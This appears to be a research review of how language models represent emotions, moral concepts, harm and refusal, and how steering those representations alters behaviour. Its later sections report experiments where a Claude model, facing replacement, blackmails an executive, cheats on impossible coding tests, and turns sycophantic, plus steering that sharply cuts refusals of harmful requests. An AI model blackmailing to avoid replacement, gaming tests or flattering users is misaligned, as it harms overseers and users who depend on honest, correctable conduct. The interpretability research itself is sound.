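Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders in *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures*. For each of 26 emotions, they chose up to ten associated words, such as "joyful" and "joyous" for joy, and recorded which latents the words activated in versions of Gemma 2 and Llama 3. They did this separately in English and Chinese.

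In a dictionary of about 16,000 latents for Gemma, the English emotion words activated 8,249 and the Chinese words 7,947, each about half the dictionary. The words for fear alone activated 986. Many of these latents presumably respond to grammar or spelling. Listing every latent that is active on an emotion word is therefore a poor way to find that emotion.

The latents that the two languages shared predicted human ratings of thousands of words about as well as the whole dictionary of latents did. Latents that neither language's emotion words had activated did significantly worse. Valence was again easier to predict than arousal. A predictor trained on one language also worked in the other, though less accurately. This is good evidence that the models use some of the same latents for emotion in both languages.

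It is much weaker evidence about the boundaries between emotion categories. In Wu and colleagues' map of the emotion words, the categories overlap and have diffuse edges. But a single word out of context is often ambiguous, and flattening thousands of dimensions into two can make separate groups overlap. A second map, in three dimensions, shows more distinct clusters, but its method used the emotion labels to arrange the words, so the clusters may come from the labels.

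### A probe that failed on ordinary text

Emotion vectors respond mainly to the emotion relevant to the current text. Sofroniew and colleagues tested whether Claude also has a lasting representation of a character's emotion, even when the character is talking about something else. They generated dialogues in which characters expressed an emotion, hid it, or discussed other things, and trained a classifier to identify the character's emotion from 15 options.

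| What the character does | Accuracy (chance is 7%) |
|---|---|
| Expresses the emotion naturally | 71% |
| Hides it | 76% |
| Discusses a neutral topic | 39% |
| Writes a story | 76% |
| Talks about other people | 83% |

Despite these strong results on dialogues held back from training, Sofroniew and colleagues concluded that the probe had probably learned quirks of the generated dialogues. When they ran it on a large collection of ordinary documents, its strongest activations were weak and came from passages with little discernible emotion. Testing on the held-back dialogues couldn't reveal this problem because they came from the same prompts and had the same quirks.

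The vectors made from stories did better on ordinary text, where their strongest activations generally fell on passages that suited the emotion. But these activations may not separate similar emotions. Hollowell collected the 20 passages that most strongly activated each of sixteen fear-related vectors in Gemma. The 320 results included only 72 distinct activation peaks, often on physical signs such as a racing heart. "Frightened" and "scared" shared 19 of their 20 passages.

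A further result from Hollowell seems to support the finer map. For every pair of emotions, Hollowell measured how far the two vectors' activations rose and fell together over about 830,000 tokens of ordinary text. These correlations closely matched the cosine similarities between the vectors ($r = 0.907$). But much of this match is built in. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the model's activations, the correlation between readings along two vectors $v$ and $w$ is

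$$\frac{v^\top \Sigma w}{\sqrt{(v^\top \Sigma v)(w^\top \Sigma w)}}.$$

If activations varied equally in every direction, the correlation between two probes' scores would equal the probes' cosine similarity, whatever the texts were about. The scores of two probes that point in almost the same direction will correlate strongly on recipes as well as on ghost stories.

### Emotions that change during a story

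Goodfire's *The Shape of Stories Inside Neural Networks* tracks emotion through stories sentence by sentence, without giving each story a single label. A story that moves from anger to fear should pass through the emotional states between them. After each sentence, the researchers asked a language model to rate the story so far for surprise, disgust, anger, happiness, sadness and fear. The surface they fitted to these ratings was two-dimensional and resembled human judgements of valence and arousal. They also recorded the activation at the last token of each sentence, fitted a surface to the activations, and drew each story as a path across it.

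This is a promising way to find intermediate states, but it doesn't yet show that they exist. Goodfire doesn't report how well the surface fits, and a fitted surface is continuous by construction, so the path along it will look continuous whether or not the activations are. Activations that fall between the usual places for anger and fear would be better evidence. If they skip from one to the other, the result would be ambiguous, because a story can turn within a single sentence.

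Stories and conversations raise another difficulty because they contain more than one person. Sofroniew and colleagues found that Claude represents the current speaker's emotion and the other speaker's emotion along nearly perpendicular directions. The 171 emotions are arranged in almost the same way in both sets of directions. The model therefore seems to have at least two copies of the map, and it can represent an angry landlord talking to a frightened tenant without mixing their emotions. Someone who averages activations over the whole conversation could mistake this for a blend of anger and fear.

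### The missing middle

None of these studies can show whether emotions have gaps between them. The reasons below are inferences from research on human categories, because none of the papers measured how much its choice of texts affected its results.

Stories written on request about one named emotion carry the same risk as artificial admixture, since few of them may fall between emotions. Keeping only comments with a single label has a similar effect. Choi and Weber went further by asking each model to name the emotion in a comment and mapping only the comments it got right, about 19% in Gemma and 14% in Mistral. These comments are likely to be typical examples of their emotions, since they were easy to classify.

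For example, suppose that comments are spread evenly along a line from pure anger to pure fear, and that the chance of classifying a comment correctly rises steadily from zero at the midpoint to 100% at either end. The middle fifth of the line contains 20% of all the comments but only 4% of the correctly classified ones, so a continuous range of emotion would seem to have a gap if we looked only at the correctly classified comments.

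Choi and Weber's results suggest that something like this may have happened. For each wrongly classified comment, they measured how far its activation lay from the boundary between the emotion people had chosen and the emotion the model had named. These activations lay much closer to the boundary than those for correctly classified comments, and Choi and Weber describe them as lying between the two emotions. If that is right, adding the wrongly classified comments, which the map leaves out, would fill its gaps.

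But a comment can be near the boundary between two emotions without being a mix of them. If typical anger is at (1, 0) and typical fear is at (0, 1), the boundary is the diagonal line through zero. A comment that is half angry and half frightened lies on this line at (0.5, 0.5), but so does a comment with no emotion, at (0, 0). The models' low accuracy makes this a serious possibility, since many of their errors may be on comments with no clear emotion.

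Even with a good sample, averaging removes the evidence of whether emotions are discrete or continuous. On the same line, anger is at 0 and fear is at 1. In one model, every text sits at one end or the other, so the averages are 0 and 1. In another, texts are spread evenly along the line and people call everything below 0.5 anger, so the averages are 0.25 and 0.75. Subtracting the overall mean of 0.5 gives vectors of −0.5 and 0.5 in the first model, and −0.25 and 0.25 in the second. The second model's vectors are shorter, but their directions and cosine similarities are the same, so a map of averages looks the same for both models.

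These problems don't undermine the evidence for a valence axis, since choosing clear cases would create gaps rather than gradients. But they mean that well-separated groups on such a map would be poor evidence of categories. An unbroken spread of averages would be equally poor evidence of a continuum, because the choice of words could produce it. For example, Anthropic's list has enough words for anger to fill in the space around it even if each word had a separate unit.

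### An experiment with mixed emotions

A better test would use passages from novels, letters and forum posts chosen without regard to their emotional content. People would rate how strongly the main character or writer feels anger, fear and other emotions, each on its own scale from 0 to 100, so that a passage could score highly on several or on none. Researchers would then record the model's activation for each passage, without averaging by emotion.

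The ratings are essential because ordinary writing may contain few mixtures of anger and fear. An empty space between the two would then say something about life, or about literature, and nothing about the model. The informative passages are the ones that people rate as mixed. The different accounts of emotion concepts predict different activations for them:

| How the model represents anger and fear | Activations for passages that people rate as mixed |
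|---|---|
| Two categories that exclude each other | Close to typical anger or typical fear, with few in between |
| Two units that can be active together | In between, where the strengths of anger and fear predict |
| A flat continuum | In between, at the same predicted points |
| A curved surface | In between, but displaced from those points in a consistent direction |

The researchers would need to fix the predicted points in advance, using clear examples of each emotion and the ratings of the mixed passages. Otherwise they could explain any displaced point by adding another unit. They would also need to measure how strong the emotion is, because passages about spreadsheets, which express neither anger nor fear, could otherwise look like an even mix of the two. As with exasperation, position can't show whether the model has two units or a flat continuum, so the researchers would need experiments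 that change the activations to decide between them.

A second set of passages could vary the mixture of anger and fear in small steps, like the blended photographs of faces. For example, a tenant might describe a landlord who kept the deposit and sent threatening messages, with the size of the deposit and the number of messages changing from passage to passage. A larger deposit should make the tenant angrier, and more messages should make the tenant more afraid. As with the temperature templates, smooth changes in the activations would prove little. But if the activations jumped suddenly where people's ratings of the same passages did not, that would be evidence of a category in the model.

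The results on arousal suggest repeating this work with passages by several writers, including people, and keeping to one character at a time. Running the same analysis on the token embeddings would show how much of the result comes from vocabulary alone. If mixed passages are rare, the researchers could write more of them. But deliberately writing mixed passages can artificially fill a gap, just as using only clear cases can create one, so the researchers would have to compare the model's activation with people's ratings for each passage.

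## Are moral and harm concepts arranged the same way?

Language models arrange emotions from unpleasant to pleasant, much as people do. Moral concepts have no equally obvious axis. Psychologists disagree about whether moral judgement has one source or several, so there is no agreed human arrangement of moral concepts to compare with a model's.

### Foundations, harm and a circle of values

According to moral foundations theory, people judge right and wrong by several distinct concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, to which its supporters later added liberty. In this theory, care, fairness and liberty protect individuals, while loyalty, authority and sanctity hold groups together. The rival theory of dyadic morality traces most moral judgements to a single source, the perception that one person is harming another. On this account, people who condemn disloyalty do so mainly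 because they think it hurts somebody.

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) describes the human evidence as graded. Studies often find several moral dimensions, but these are correlated. Brain scans show overlapping but distinguishable patterns of activity for different moral concerns. The division of moral concerns into two groups also varies between cultures.

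Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values covers what people want from life rather than what they condemn. *Whose Values?* (2025) recounts that Schwartz first identified ten values, such as security and benevolence, from a questionnaire given to 9,140 students and teachers in 20 countries. A later version of the theory has 19. The values form a circle on which neighbours are compatible and opposites conflict, and Schwartz regards the circle as a continuum, like a colour wheel. *Value Faces* (2026) found the same order in people's conversations. The correlation between two values fell steadily with their distance on the circle, from 0.26 for neighbours to −0.17 for opposites.

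### A shared component in six foundations

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, looked for six moral foundations in three OLMo models. Each foundation had 40 pairs of sentences, one moral and one neutral, matched for length, grammar and topic. A probe trained on 32 of the pairs gave a direction for each foundation. The cosine similarities between these directions would be near 1 if a model merely detected moral content, and near 0 if the foundations had nothing in common.

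In the smallest model, the average was 0.26. To picture this, suppose each direction $v_i$ combines a shared direction $s$ with a direction of its own, $u_i$, where all of these have length 1 and are perpendicular:

$$v_i = 0.51\,s + 0.86\,u_i.$$

Any two foundations then have a cosine similarity of $0.51^2 = 0.26$. The other two models gave similar figures.

Reblitz-Richardson built directions for sentiment, register, grammaticality, tense, number and topic in the same way. The average similarity between these directions was only 0.013, so the shared component among the moral foundations doesn't come from the method alone. It could still reflect emotional charge, as Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges. The comparison is also uneven, because the foundations all belong to one domain, while concepts like tense and sentiment have little to do with each other. Directions for related concepts in another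 domain, such as six kinds of illness, might also share a component.

The directions show no sign of the theory's two groups. At one representative layer, the similarities range only from 0.19 (care and authority) to 0.33 (loyalty and authority). Pairs within a group average 0.265, and pairs across groups average 0.260. But no difference could have reached significance in the formal test, because six foundations can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways, which makes the smallest possible p-value 0.10.

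The small training sets are a more serious problem. Each probe had 2,049 adjustable numbers and was trained on only 64 sentences. The directions stayed fairly stable in the later layers when those sentences were resampled, but they changed a lot when the examples came from a different source. Reblitz-Richardson made new directions from 30 vignettes by other researchers, five for each foundation. The old and new directions for the same foundation had similarities of only 0.07 to 0.21, while directions for different foundations within one dataset averaged about 0.4 or more. The small number of vignettes probably explains part of this, but a direction labelled "care" clearly depends heavily on its examples.

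When Reblitz-Richardson clustered the moral sentences without labels, the clusters barely matched the foundations. The adjusted mutual information, which is 0 for chance and 1 for a perfect match, never exceeded 0.03. The probes were almost perfectly accurate, so the result resembles the mismatch Azari and colleagues found for emotions. However, each probe only distinguished moral sentences from neutral ones, so its accuracy doesn't show that the model separates care from loyalty.

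The study also included dilemmas, the moral counterpart of mixed emotions. In one, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller, which sets care against authority. On average, about 12% of the squared length of a dilemma's direction lay in the plane of its two foundations, compared with 4% for planes of unrelated foundations. Reblitz-Richardson suggests the rest represents the conflict. Some of it probably reflects style, since the dilemmas are short narratives and the other sentences are plain statements.

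### Fourteen models and the case for pluralism

Yu and colleagues studied 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They wrote or collected more than 200 short scenarios for each of five moral foundations, and a similar number about breaches of social convention. They computed each foundation's vector by subtracting the average activation for the convention breaches from the average for that foundation's scenarios. They then measured how far along each vector the activations for Reddit posts lay, using posts that people had labelled by foundation.

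In all seven models without assistant training, the vector for each moral foundation separated posts about that foundation from a non-moral baseline at the best layer. Yu and colleagues conclude that models represent morality along several irreducible dimensions, which supports pluralism over the view that morality has a single dimension, harm.

The separation was modest. Authority was the most separable foundation. In the typical model, a randomly chosen authority post scored higher than a baseline post about 61% of the time, against 50% by chance. The figure for loyalty was 56%. More importantly, a single general harm direction could separate all five kinds of post from the baseline.

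Comparisons between moral foundations are more direct evidence about pluralism, and they don't show five clearly separate concerns. Loyalty and authority nearly coincided in all 14 models. Fairness was closer to authority than to care in 12 models, and sanctity was separate from the other foundations in 12. Reblitz-Richardson found similar relationships among loyalty, authority and fairness, but in those results sanctity most often grouped with care.

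Even five well-separated directions would not refute the harm account, because they could reflect differences in topic. Posts about betrayal mention friends and promises, while posts about impurity mention bodies and food, so a person who judged both entirely by harm could still tell them apart. The theories differ on what makes an act seem wrong, so a better test would vary the perceived harm within one topic and check whether the model's representation of wrongness changed with it.

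Yu and colleagues also searched sparse autoencoders for the latents closest in direction to each foundation vector. In one Llama model, some care latents responded to physical suffering and others to emotional distress. The researchers interpreted this as a foundation breaking down into its parts, but a large dictionary could produce the same latents by dividing a continuum. Some latents also fit their assigned foundations only loosely. One assigned to authority responded to mentions of assistants and their job titles, and one assigned to fairness responded to the quality of scientific studies.

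Steering gives better evidence that the vectors matter. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, adding the vector changed answers to a moral questionnaire roughly in proportion to its strength. Vectors built from ten latents usually worked better. But the researchers searched every layer for one with a positive, nearly linear response, which made a positive result more likely. They also scored each vector on the questions for its own foundation. A vector that increased agreement with every moral statement would pass this test, so the test can't show that the foundations are separate.

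### How the baseline changes the geometry

Contrasting each foundation with the others would build separation in. Suppose the average activation for foundation $i$ is $g + s + u_i$, where $g$ is present in all text, $s$ is shared by moral text and $u_i$ belongs to one foundation. Let $s$ and the $u_i$ be perpendicular and equally long. Subtracting a neutral average, $g$, leaves $s + u_i$, and any two foundations have a cosine similarity of 0.5. Subtracting the average of the other four foundations instead gives

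$$v_i = u_i - \tfrac14\sum_{j \ne i} u_j.$$

The shared part has gone, and the similarity between any two foundations is −0.25. The activations haven't changed, only the baseline.

Yu and colleagues' method allows either baseline, but their main results use breaches of convention. That choice avoids building in separation between concepts, but using a single baseline for every concept can create a shared component. Reblitz-Richardson showed this by contrasting six non-moral concepts with one common set of neutral sentences. The concepts' average similarity was 0.53, twice that of the moral foundations when contrasted with matched sentences.

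The same issue makes it hard to compare morality with emotion. Sofroniew and colleagues subtracted the average over all 171 emotions, which removes anything the emotions share. Their map therefore can't show whether emotions have a common component like the one Reblitz-Richardson found for morality.

### Fifty-five harms along one line

Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, trained probes for 55 kinds of harm, including employment scams, weapons and racial hatred. In nearly every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one dimension accounted for at least 95% of the squared length of the probe directions. If $k$ directions have equal lengths and every pair has cosine similarity $c$, the largest component's share is

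$$\frac{1+(k-1)c}{k}.$$

For the six moral foundations, this is about 0.38. For 55 directions, a share of 0.95 requires a similarity of about 0.95, so the harm probes were nearly identical.

This is weak evidence that the model treats all harms alike. Each probe was trained on ten harmful prompts and ten ordinary instructions, and the ordinary instructions served as the baseline for every kind of harm. The probes could therefore have learned any difference between the two sources of prompts. The words they scored highest suggest that they partly did. The top ten words for weapons at one layer included "Talal", "Halifax" and "the", and nine of the ten reappeared for data theft at another layer. On prompts from other datasets, average accuracy fell from 90% to 65%.

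Shah and colleagues also removed each probe's direction and trained another probe on what remained. The new probes were still highly accurate, so the information that distinguished harmful prompts lay along more than one direction.

### One refusal direction or several?

Andy Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that one direction could largely control whether a model refuses a request. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this holds for different reasons to refuse. Its 11 categories included hate speech and crime, but also incomplete questions and requests that assume the model has a body.

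The directions for these categories typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and refusals on safety grounds resembled each other more than they resembled refusals for lack of information. Most categories used the same pool of harmless prompts as their baseline. In Reblitz-Richardson's study, unrelated concepts with a shared baseline reached a similarity of 0.53, so similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 alone are poor evidence of a common refusal component.

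Removing directions gives stronger evidence. In Gemma 2 9B, removing any single category's direction stopped at most 14% of the refusals in a mixed test, while removing one direction built from all 11 categories stopped 81%. The simple model, in which each direction is a shared part plus a specific part ($s + u_i$), can explain the difference. In that model, removing one direction leaves half of the shared part in place, and removing the average of all 11 leaves a twelfth.

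Adding any of the directions made the models refuse more, including when the request was harmless. At the strengths that Joad and colleagues report in most detail, the models refused nearly everything, so the directions could hardly have differed in refusal rate. The refusals did differ in style, with some directions producing moral objections and others producing confusion or reminders that the model isn't human.

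Sparse autoencoders showed a similar mixture, with a few latents shared by many categories and a larger number of specialised ones. Several of the shared latents had labels about harm in one dataset and about the model's limitations in another, so their labels depended on the examples.

Comparing directions at only one layer can exaggerate the differences between them. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) found that the refusal directions for English and Bashkir were almost perpendicular at the layer it used for English, but the Bashkir refusal signal was strongest several layers later.

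### Is severity graded?

A model could have separate units for fraud and violence and still represent the seriousness of a harm by degrees. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) measures how closely an activation aligns with a learned harm direction at each layer. For harmful prompts, this alignment score starts near zero, rises through the middle layers and ends above about 0.4, while for harmless prompts it stays near zero on average.

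The score is continuous, but it may not measure severity. A direction that distinguishes harmful from harmless prompts may give a higher score when the harm is more obvious. A blunt request for help shoplifting could score higher than a disguised request for a nerve agent.

*MME-Safety* (2026), a benchmark of requests that combine text and images, has labels that could separate the two. Its severity ratings run from 0 for harmless requests to between 7 and 10 for lethal or catastrophic ones, and disguised versions of a request get the same rating as the plain version. Researchers could check whether activations follow the rating when the disguise changes. They would also need graded cases within one topic, because lethal requests tend to involve different subjects from minor ones. The Tylenol example, in which a larger dose raised the activation of Claude's "terrified" vector, is graded in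 this way, but the vector represents fear rather than harm.

Severity may also depend on who is harmed. *The Pain Axis* (2026) built a direction for pain in 25 models. Sentences about pain scored an average of 0.84 in the first person but −0.07 in the third. A monitor that used this direction to measure harm could miss suffering described in the third person.

### Values in a circular order

Schwartz's values have better evidence for an order. Han, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, collected models' answers to real users' questions and had another model judge whether each answer expressed a given value. They subtracted the average activation for answers that didn't express the value from the average for those that did. The resulting vectors reproduced the relationships between values that Schwartz's theory describes. *Steering Geometry* (2026) likewise found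 high similarity between compatible values and low or negative similarity between conflicting ones.

The negative similarities are the more informative result. *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items* (2025) describes negative correlations as essential to Schwartz's theory and a challenge for methods based on text embeddings. The challenge probably arises because people discuss opposing values, such as tradition and novelty, together, so the words for them occur in similar contexts.

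Overlapping labels could still produce part of the circle. If the same answers count as expressing both benevolence and universalism, the two vectors will be similar however the model itself organises these values. But researchers can test the order against many alternatives, since ten values can be arranged around a circle in 181,440 ways, ignoring rotations and reflections. *Beyond Independent Labels* (2026) uses randomly ordered circles as a control when detecting values in text, and the same control would suit activations.

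Yu and colleagues also linked the circle to moral foundations. They steered models from authority towards care and gave them a questionnaire about Schwartz's values. The answers moved in the predicted direction in 64 of 84 comparisons, though some outcomes were averages of others, so the comparisons were not all independent. Answers about political ideology moved as predicted in only 4 of 14 models.

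### Which concepts have an order?

| Concepts | Best-supported arrangement in models | Evidence still needed |
|---|---|---|
| Emotions | An order from unpleasant to pleasant | Activations for mixed emotions |
| Schwartz's values | A roughly circular order | Labels that don't overlap, and cases between values |
| Moral foundations | A shared component plus specific ones | Comparison with related non-moral concepts |
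| Reasons for refusal | A shared component plus specific ones | A matched baseline for each reason |
| Kinds of harm | Unclear | Larger samples with matched harmless prompts |
| Severity of harm | Unclear | Graded cases within one topic |

Political bias may belong with the ordered concepts, but the manifold that Bhalla and colleagues found came from synthetic examples.

Emotions and values have opposites, which helps to order them. Joy partly excludes misery, and a desire for novelty conflicts with a desire for tradition. Moral foundations don't oppose each other like this, since one act can be cruel, unfair and disloyal at once. It is therefore unsurprising that the foundations share a component but have no clear order, and this doesn't mean that they have sharp boundaries.

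Existing data could help test those boundaries. Yu and colleagues started with about 61,000 Reddit posts but kept only those with a single, confident label. As in the emotion studies, this removes many of the cases most likely to fall between categories. People assigned some of the excluded posts to several foundations, and a model's activations on those posts could show whether the space between care and fairness is really empty.

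## Does behaviour follow the category or the position?

A model's activations can contain an orderly map of emotions that has little influence on what the model does. Sofroniew and colleagues found a small example in Claude. At every layer they checked, the activity of the "blissful" vector on a task's description was about equally good at predicting how much Claude liked the task. But adding the vector changed Claude's choices strongly in the middle layers and very little in the others.

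### What each view predicts

An emotion vector can be split into three parts:

$$v_e = V_e\,w_V + A_e\,w_A + u_e.$$

Here $w_V$ and $w_A$ are perpendicular directions for valence and arousal, $V_e$ and $A_e$ give the emotion's position along them, and $u_e$ is the rest of the emotion's representation. If behaviour depends only on position ($V_e$ and $A_e$), two emotions with the same valence and arousal should have the same effect. If the specific emotion also matters, $u_e$ affects behaviour too, and the two emotions should have different effects.

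Equal effects would be good evidence that the behaviour in question follows position. Different effects would be weaker evidence that it follows category. They would show that valence and arousal aren't enough to explain the behaviour, but the difference could come from a third dimension, such as the one from approach to avoidance that separates anger from fear.

Comparing opposite emotions doesn't show whether behaviour follows the category or the position. Desperation and calm differ in valence, arousal and category, so both views predict that they will affect behaviour differently.

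### Preferences and valence

Sofroniew and colleagues steered Claude with vectors for 35 emotions. This experiment produced the earlier figures for Claude's preferences, a gain of 212 Elo points with "blissful" and a loss of 303 with "hostile". Without steering, the Elo scores of the 64 activities in the experiment ranged from 521 to 2,885. An emotion's steering effect correlated closely with how well its vector's activation had predicted Claude's preferences without steering ($r = 0.85$).

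Across emotions, the strength of the link between a vector's activity and preference correlated at 0.76 with the emotion's valence, as rated by Claude, so valence accounts for about 58% of the variation. The remaining variation could come from arousal, noise or something particular to each emotion. Vectors for calmer emotions also tended to be more active on the preferred activities.

Strong steering may affect an activity's score partly by changing what Claude takes the activity to be. When asked to describe defrauding elderly people of their savings, Claude normally declined. With "blissful" added at a strength of 0.3 (30% of the typical length of an activation), it called the fraud "a delightful and heartwarming activity". At 0.5, the strength used in the preference experiment, it wrote about brightening someone's day and didn't mention fraud.

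A steering strength of 0.5 is also far outside the normal range. The highest "blissful" reading for any of the 64 activities was 0.038. If these readings are cosine similarities, as elsewhere in the study, steering moved the activations more than ten times as far along that direction as any activity did.

### Blackmail and cheating

The experiments on misbehaviour used much weaker steering. In one, Claude plays an email assistant that learns it will soon be replaced, and that the executive in charge is having an affair. In another, Claude must write code that passes impossible tests. In one task, the code must add up a list of numbers faster than Python can. Claude can cheat by checking whether the first few numbers are evenly spaced and, if so, using a formula that is wrong for many other lists.

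| Steering, at a strength of 0.05 | Blackmail | Cheating on the list task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% | 100% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% | 0% |

Across seven coding tasks, cheating rose from about 5% to about 70% as steering went from −0.1 to +0.1 along "desperate", and fell from about 65% to about 10% along "calm". (The blackmail tests used an earlier version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, because the final version recognised the scenario as a test too often to blackmail anyone.)

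These effects are large, but desperation and calm are opposites in both valence and arousal, so the table can't separate position from category. Sofroniew and colleagues also found that steering towards "happy" and steering towards "sad" both reduced blackmail in the blackmail scenario, so unpleasantness alone doesn't cause it. Position could still explain this if blackmail becomes common only in states that are both unpleasant and agitated, as desperation is but happiness and sadness are not.

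The results for nervousness are harder to explain by position. Steering away from "nervous" increased blackmail, while steering towards "calm" eliminated it. Yet both should move the model to much the same place in valence and arousal, a more pleasant and less agitated state. If the vectors move the model where their names suggest, no rule that depends only on valence and arousal can produce both results.

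This result is the study's best evidence that valence and arousal aren't enough to explain behaviour. In the transcripts with reduced nervousness, Claude seemed confident and expressed few moral reservations. The behaviour could therefore depend on a third dimension of confidence or power, rather than on a separate category of nervousness.

Steering towards anger increased blackmail up to a strength of about 0.025, then reduced it. At 0.1, Claude was so enraged in its writing that it told the whole company about the affair, which gave away its leverage. Strong steering away from "calm" often had the same result. Blackmail fell in these cases while Claude's behaviour arguably got worse, so a broader measure of harm might not have fallen.

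For comparison, the researchers steered with "deflection" vectors, built from dialogues in which a speaker hides an emotion. These had little or no effect on blackmail, so a vector's connection with anger or desperation is not enough to change the behaviour.

### Sycophancy and harshness

Sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, follows valence (how pleasant an emotion is) more closely. Steering Claude towards "happy", "loving" or "calm" made it more sycophantic, and steering away from them made it less sycophantic but harsher. Happiness and calm differ in arousal, so their shared effect suggests that valence matters more than arousal for sycophancy. Steering towards "desperate", "angry" or "afraid" made Claude harsher, while the effect on sycophancy varied with the strength of the steering.

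One user claimed to paint events before they happened. Claude normally suggested, politely, that the matches were coincidences. Adding "loving" at a strength of 0.1 made it tell the user not to fear their "gift". Subtracting "loving" made it blunter than usual, and subtracting "calm" made it swear and tell the user to see a psychiatrist immediately.

### Steering along the axes themselves

Researchers can also steer along valence and arousal directly, without choosing an emotion. In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, Lihao Sun and colleagues did this at every layer of Llama 3.1-8B. Raising arousal reduced refusals of harmful requests from 87% to 5%. Lowering it increased refusals of harmless requests that look dangerous, from 8% to 86% on one benchmark. Steering along nine random directions changed refusal rates by no more than 2 or 3 percentage points. Valence had less consistent effects.

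The largest changes came at a strength of 0.45, where arousal steering made 29 to 71% of the outputs abnormal. Garbled text doesn't count as a refusal, so it may explain part of the drop in refusals to 5%. At 0.10, where nearly all the outputs were normal, the refusal rate for harmful requests ranged only from 82.5% to 90%. The evidence from Qwen3-14B is cleaner because its refusal rate ranged from 67% to 95.5% with under 1% of outputs abnormal, although it needed much stronger steering.

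Sun and colleagues measured sycophancy by how often Llama chose the user's answer to multiple-choice questions about opinions. On political questions, Llama agreed with the user 78% of the time without steering, 61% with lower arousal, 84% with higher arousal and 47% with lower valence. On questions about language research, however, steering valence in either direction reduced agreement.

The result for arousal seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that "calm" makes Claude more sycophantic. But calm is also pleasant, and its positive valence may outweigh its low arousal. The results may also differ because agreeing with a political opinion is different from humouring a delusion.

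Sun and colleagues tested position more directly in an appendix. They steered Llama with six individual emotions at a strength of 0.30 and gave it the harmful requests again. Without steering, Llama refused 86.5% of the requests. The valence and arousal scores below are Llama's own ratings of the emotion words, from −1 to 1.

| Emotion added | Valence | Arousal | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | −0.67 | 0.87 | 97.5% |
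| Fear | −0.70 | 0.80 | 92.5% |
| Disgust | −0.80 | 0.73 | 98.0% |
| Sadness | −0.80 | −0.60 | 98.5% |
| Joy | 0.90 | 0.87 | 95.5% |
| Excitement | 0.87 | 0.93 | 93.8% |

If the arousal axis explained the changes in refusal, excitement and joy should have reduced it, but all six emotions increased it. Joy and sadness are at nearly opposite corners of the plane, yet their effects differ by only 3 points. The specific emotion also explains little here, since the effects are so similar.

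A likely reason is that all six vectors were computed against the same baseline of neutral comments. They therefore share whatever distinguishes emotional comments from neutral ones, and that shared part may increase refusal. Sun and colleagues removed the average of the emotion vectors before fitting their two axes, so the axes may not contain the shared part. Subtracting the same average from each emotion vector and steering again would test this explanation.

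### Does steering work by promoting certain words?

Sun and colleagues propose an explanation for the effects of the axes, which they call lexical mediation. Refusal words lie towards the unpleasant, low-arousal side of the valence-arousal plane, so steering in that direction makes them more likely. Once Llama has written "I can't", it will probably go on to refuse. The phrase appeared in 77.1% of Llama's refusals and in none of its compliant answers, while 19.1% of compliant answers began with "Here".

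Steering toward higher arousal at a strength of 0.30 cut the odds of a refusal word coming first, rather than a compliance word, by a factor of about 280 on average. The refusal rate fell from 86.5% to 59.5%.

To test whether the words cause refusal, the researchers recorded how strongly Llama favoured each of 21 typical tokens at the start of its answer, then held those scores fixed throughout the rest of it. Refusal fell from 86.5% to 26%, while fixing the scores of 21 random tokens had no effect. With arousal lowered at a strength of 0.10, fixing the typical tokens' scores reduced refusal from 90% to 44%.

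This is good evidence that refusals depend on those words, but weaker evidence that steering works only through them. Steering raised the refusal rate by 3.5 points when the scores were free to change and by 18 points when they were fixed. The fixed scores came from a steered first word, so they already included some of steering's effect. It would be more informative to fix them at their unsteered values and see whether steering still changed the refusal rate.

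Refusal and compliance words differ about three times as much in valence as in arousal, so their positions also don't explain why arousal had the more consistent effect.

Lexical mediation would make refusal depend on position for a rather shallow reason. Llama might refuse more because "can't" resembles gloomy words, not because it represents the request or itself as being in an emotional state. Some of Anthropic's results are hard to explain this way. For example, when "desperate" steering made Claude cheat on the list task, the transcript showed no clear signs of desperation.

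### Hidden valence behind identical text

*Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (Berg and Kaiser, 2026) separated the effect of valence from the effect of words more fully. The researchers had models write short passages about visiting two places with meaningless names, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2". The models then reread the same text while the researchers added a valence vector to the parts about one zone. They removed the vector before asking the models which zone to continue in.

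The text was identical in every condition, and only the stored results of the model's earlier computation, which it uses to produce new tokens, differed. A more positive vector made models more likely to choose the steered zone, in proportion to its strength. The effect was robust in five of the seven models, and random vectors of the same length had much smaller effects, centred near zero. Emotional words can't account for the choice, because the text didn't vary and neither zone's name is pleasant or unpleasant.

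The effect was almost absent in a base version of OLMo-2-32B. It emerged mainly when training taught the model to prefer some answers over others. The base model's activations also yielded a vector for valence, but the model's choices barely depended on that vector.

Berg and Kaiser's vector combined four pleasant states with four unpleasant ones, including dread and frustration. Their result shows that a general valence signal can affect choices, but not whether dread and frustration affect them differently. Choosing the nicer of two places is also the sort of decision in which valence should matter most.

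### Fear, anger and gambling

Gambling gives a clearer contrast between two unpleasant, highly aroused emotions. In people, anger tends to increase risk-taking and fear to reduce it. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, offered Qwen3-4B choices such as a guaranteed $5 or a 10% chance of $100. They described its choices with the curve

$$P(\text{gamble}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\tau\,\Delta EV + b)}},$$

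where $\Delta EV$ is the gamble's average payout minus the guaranteed amount, here $5. The number $\tau$ measures how much the model responds to this difference, and $b$ is its general inclination to gamble.

Prompting the model to feel fear almost eliminated gambling, whereas prompting it to feel anger made it accept gambles even when the guaranteed amount was worth more. The model may only have been acting out what it had read about frightened and angry people. Adding emotion vectors to its activations, which requires no instruction to feel an emotion, also moved its choices in the directions seen in people, but the effects were smaller and less reliable.

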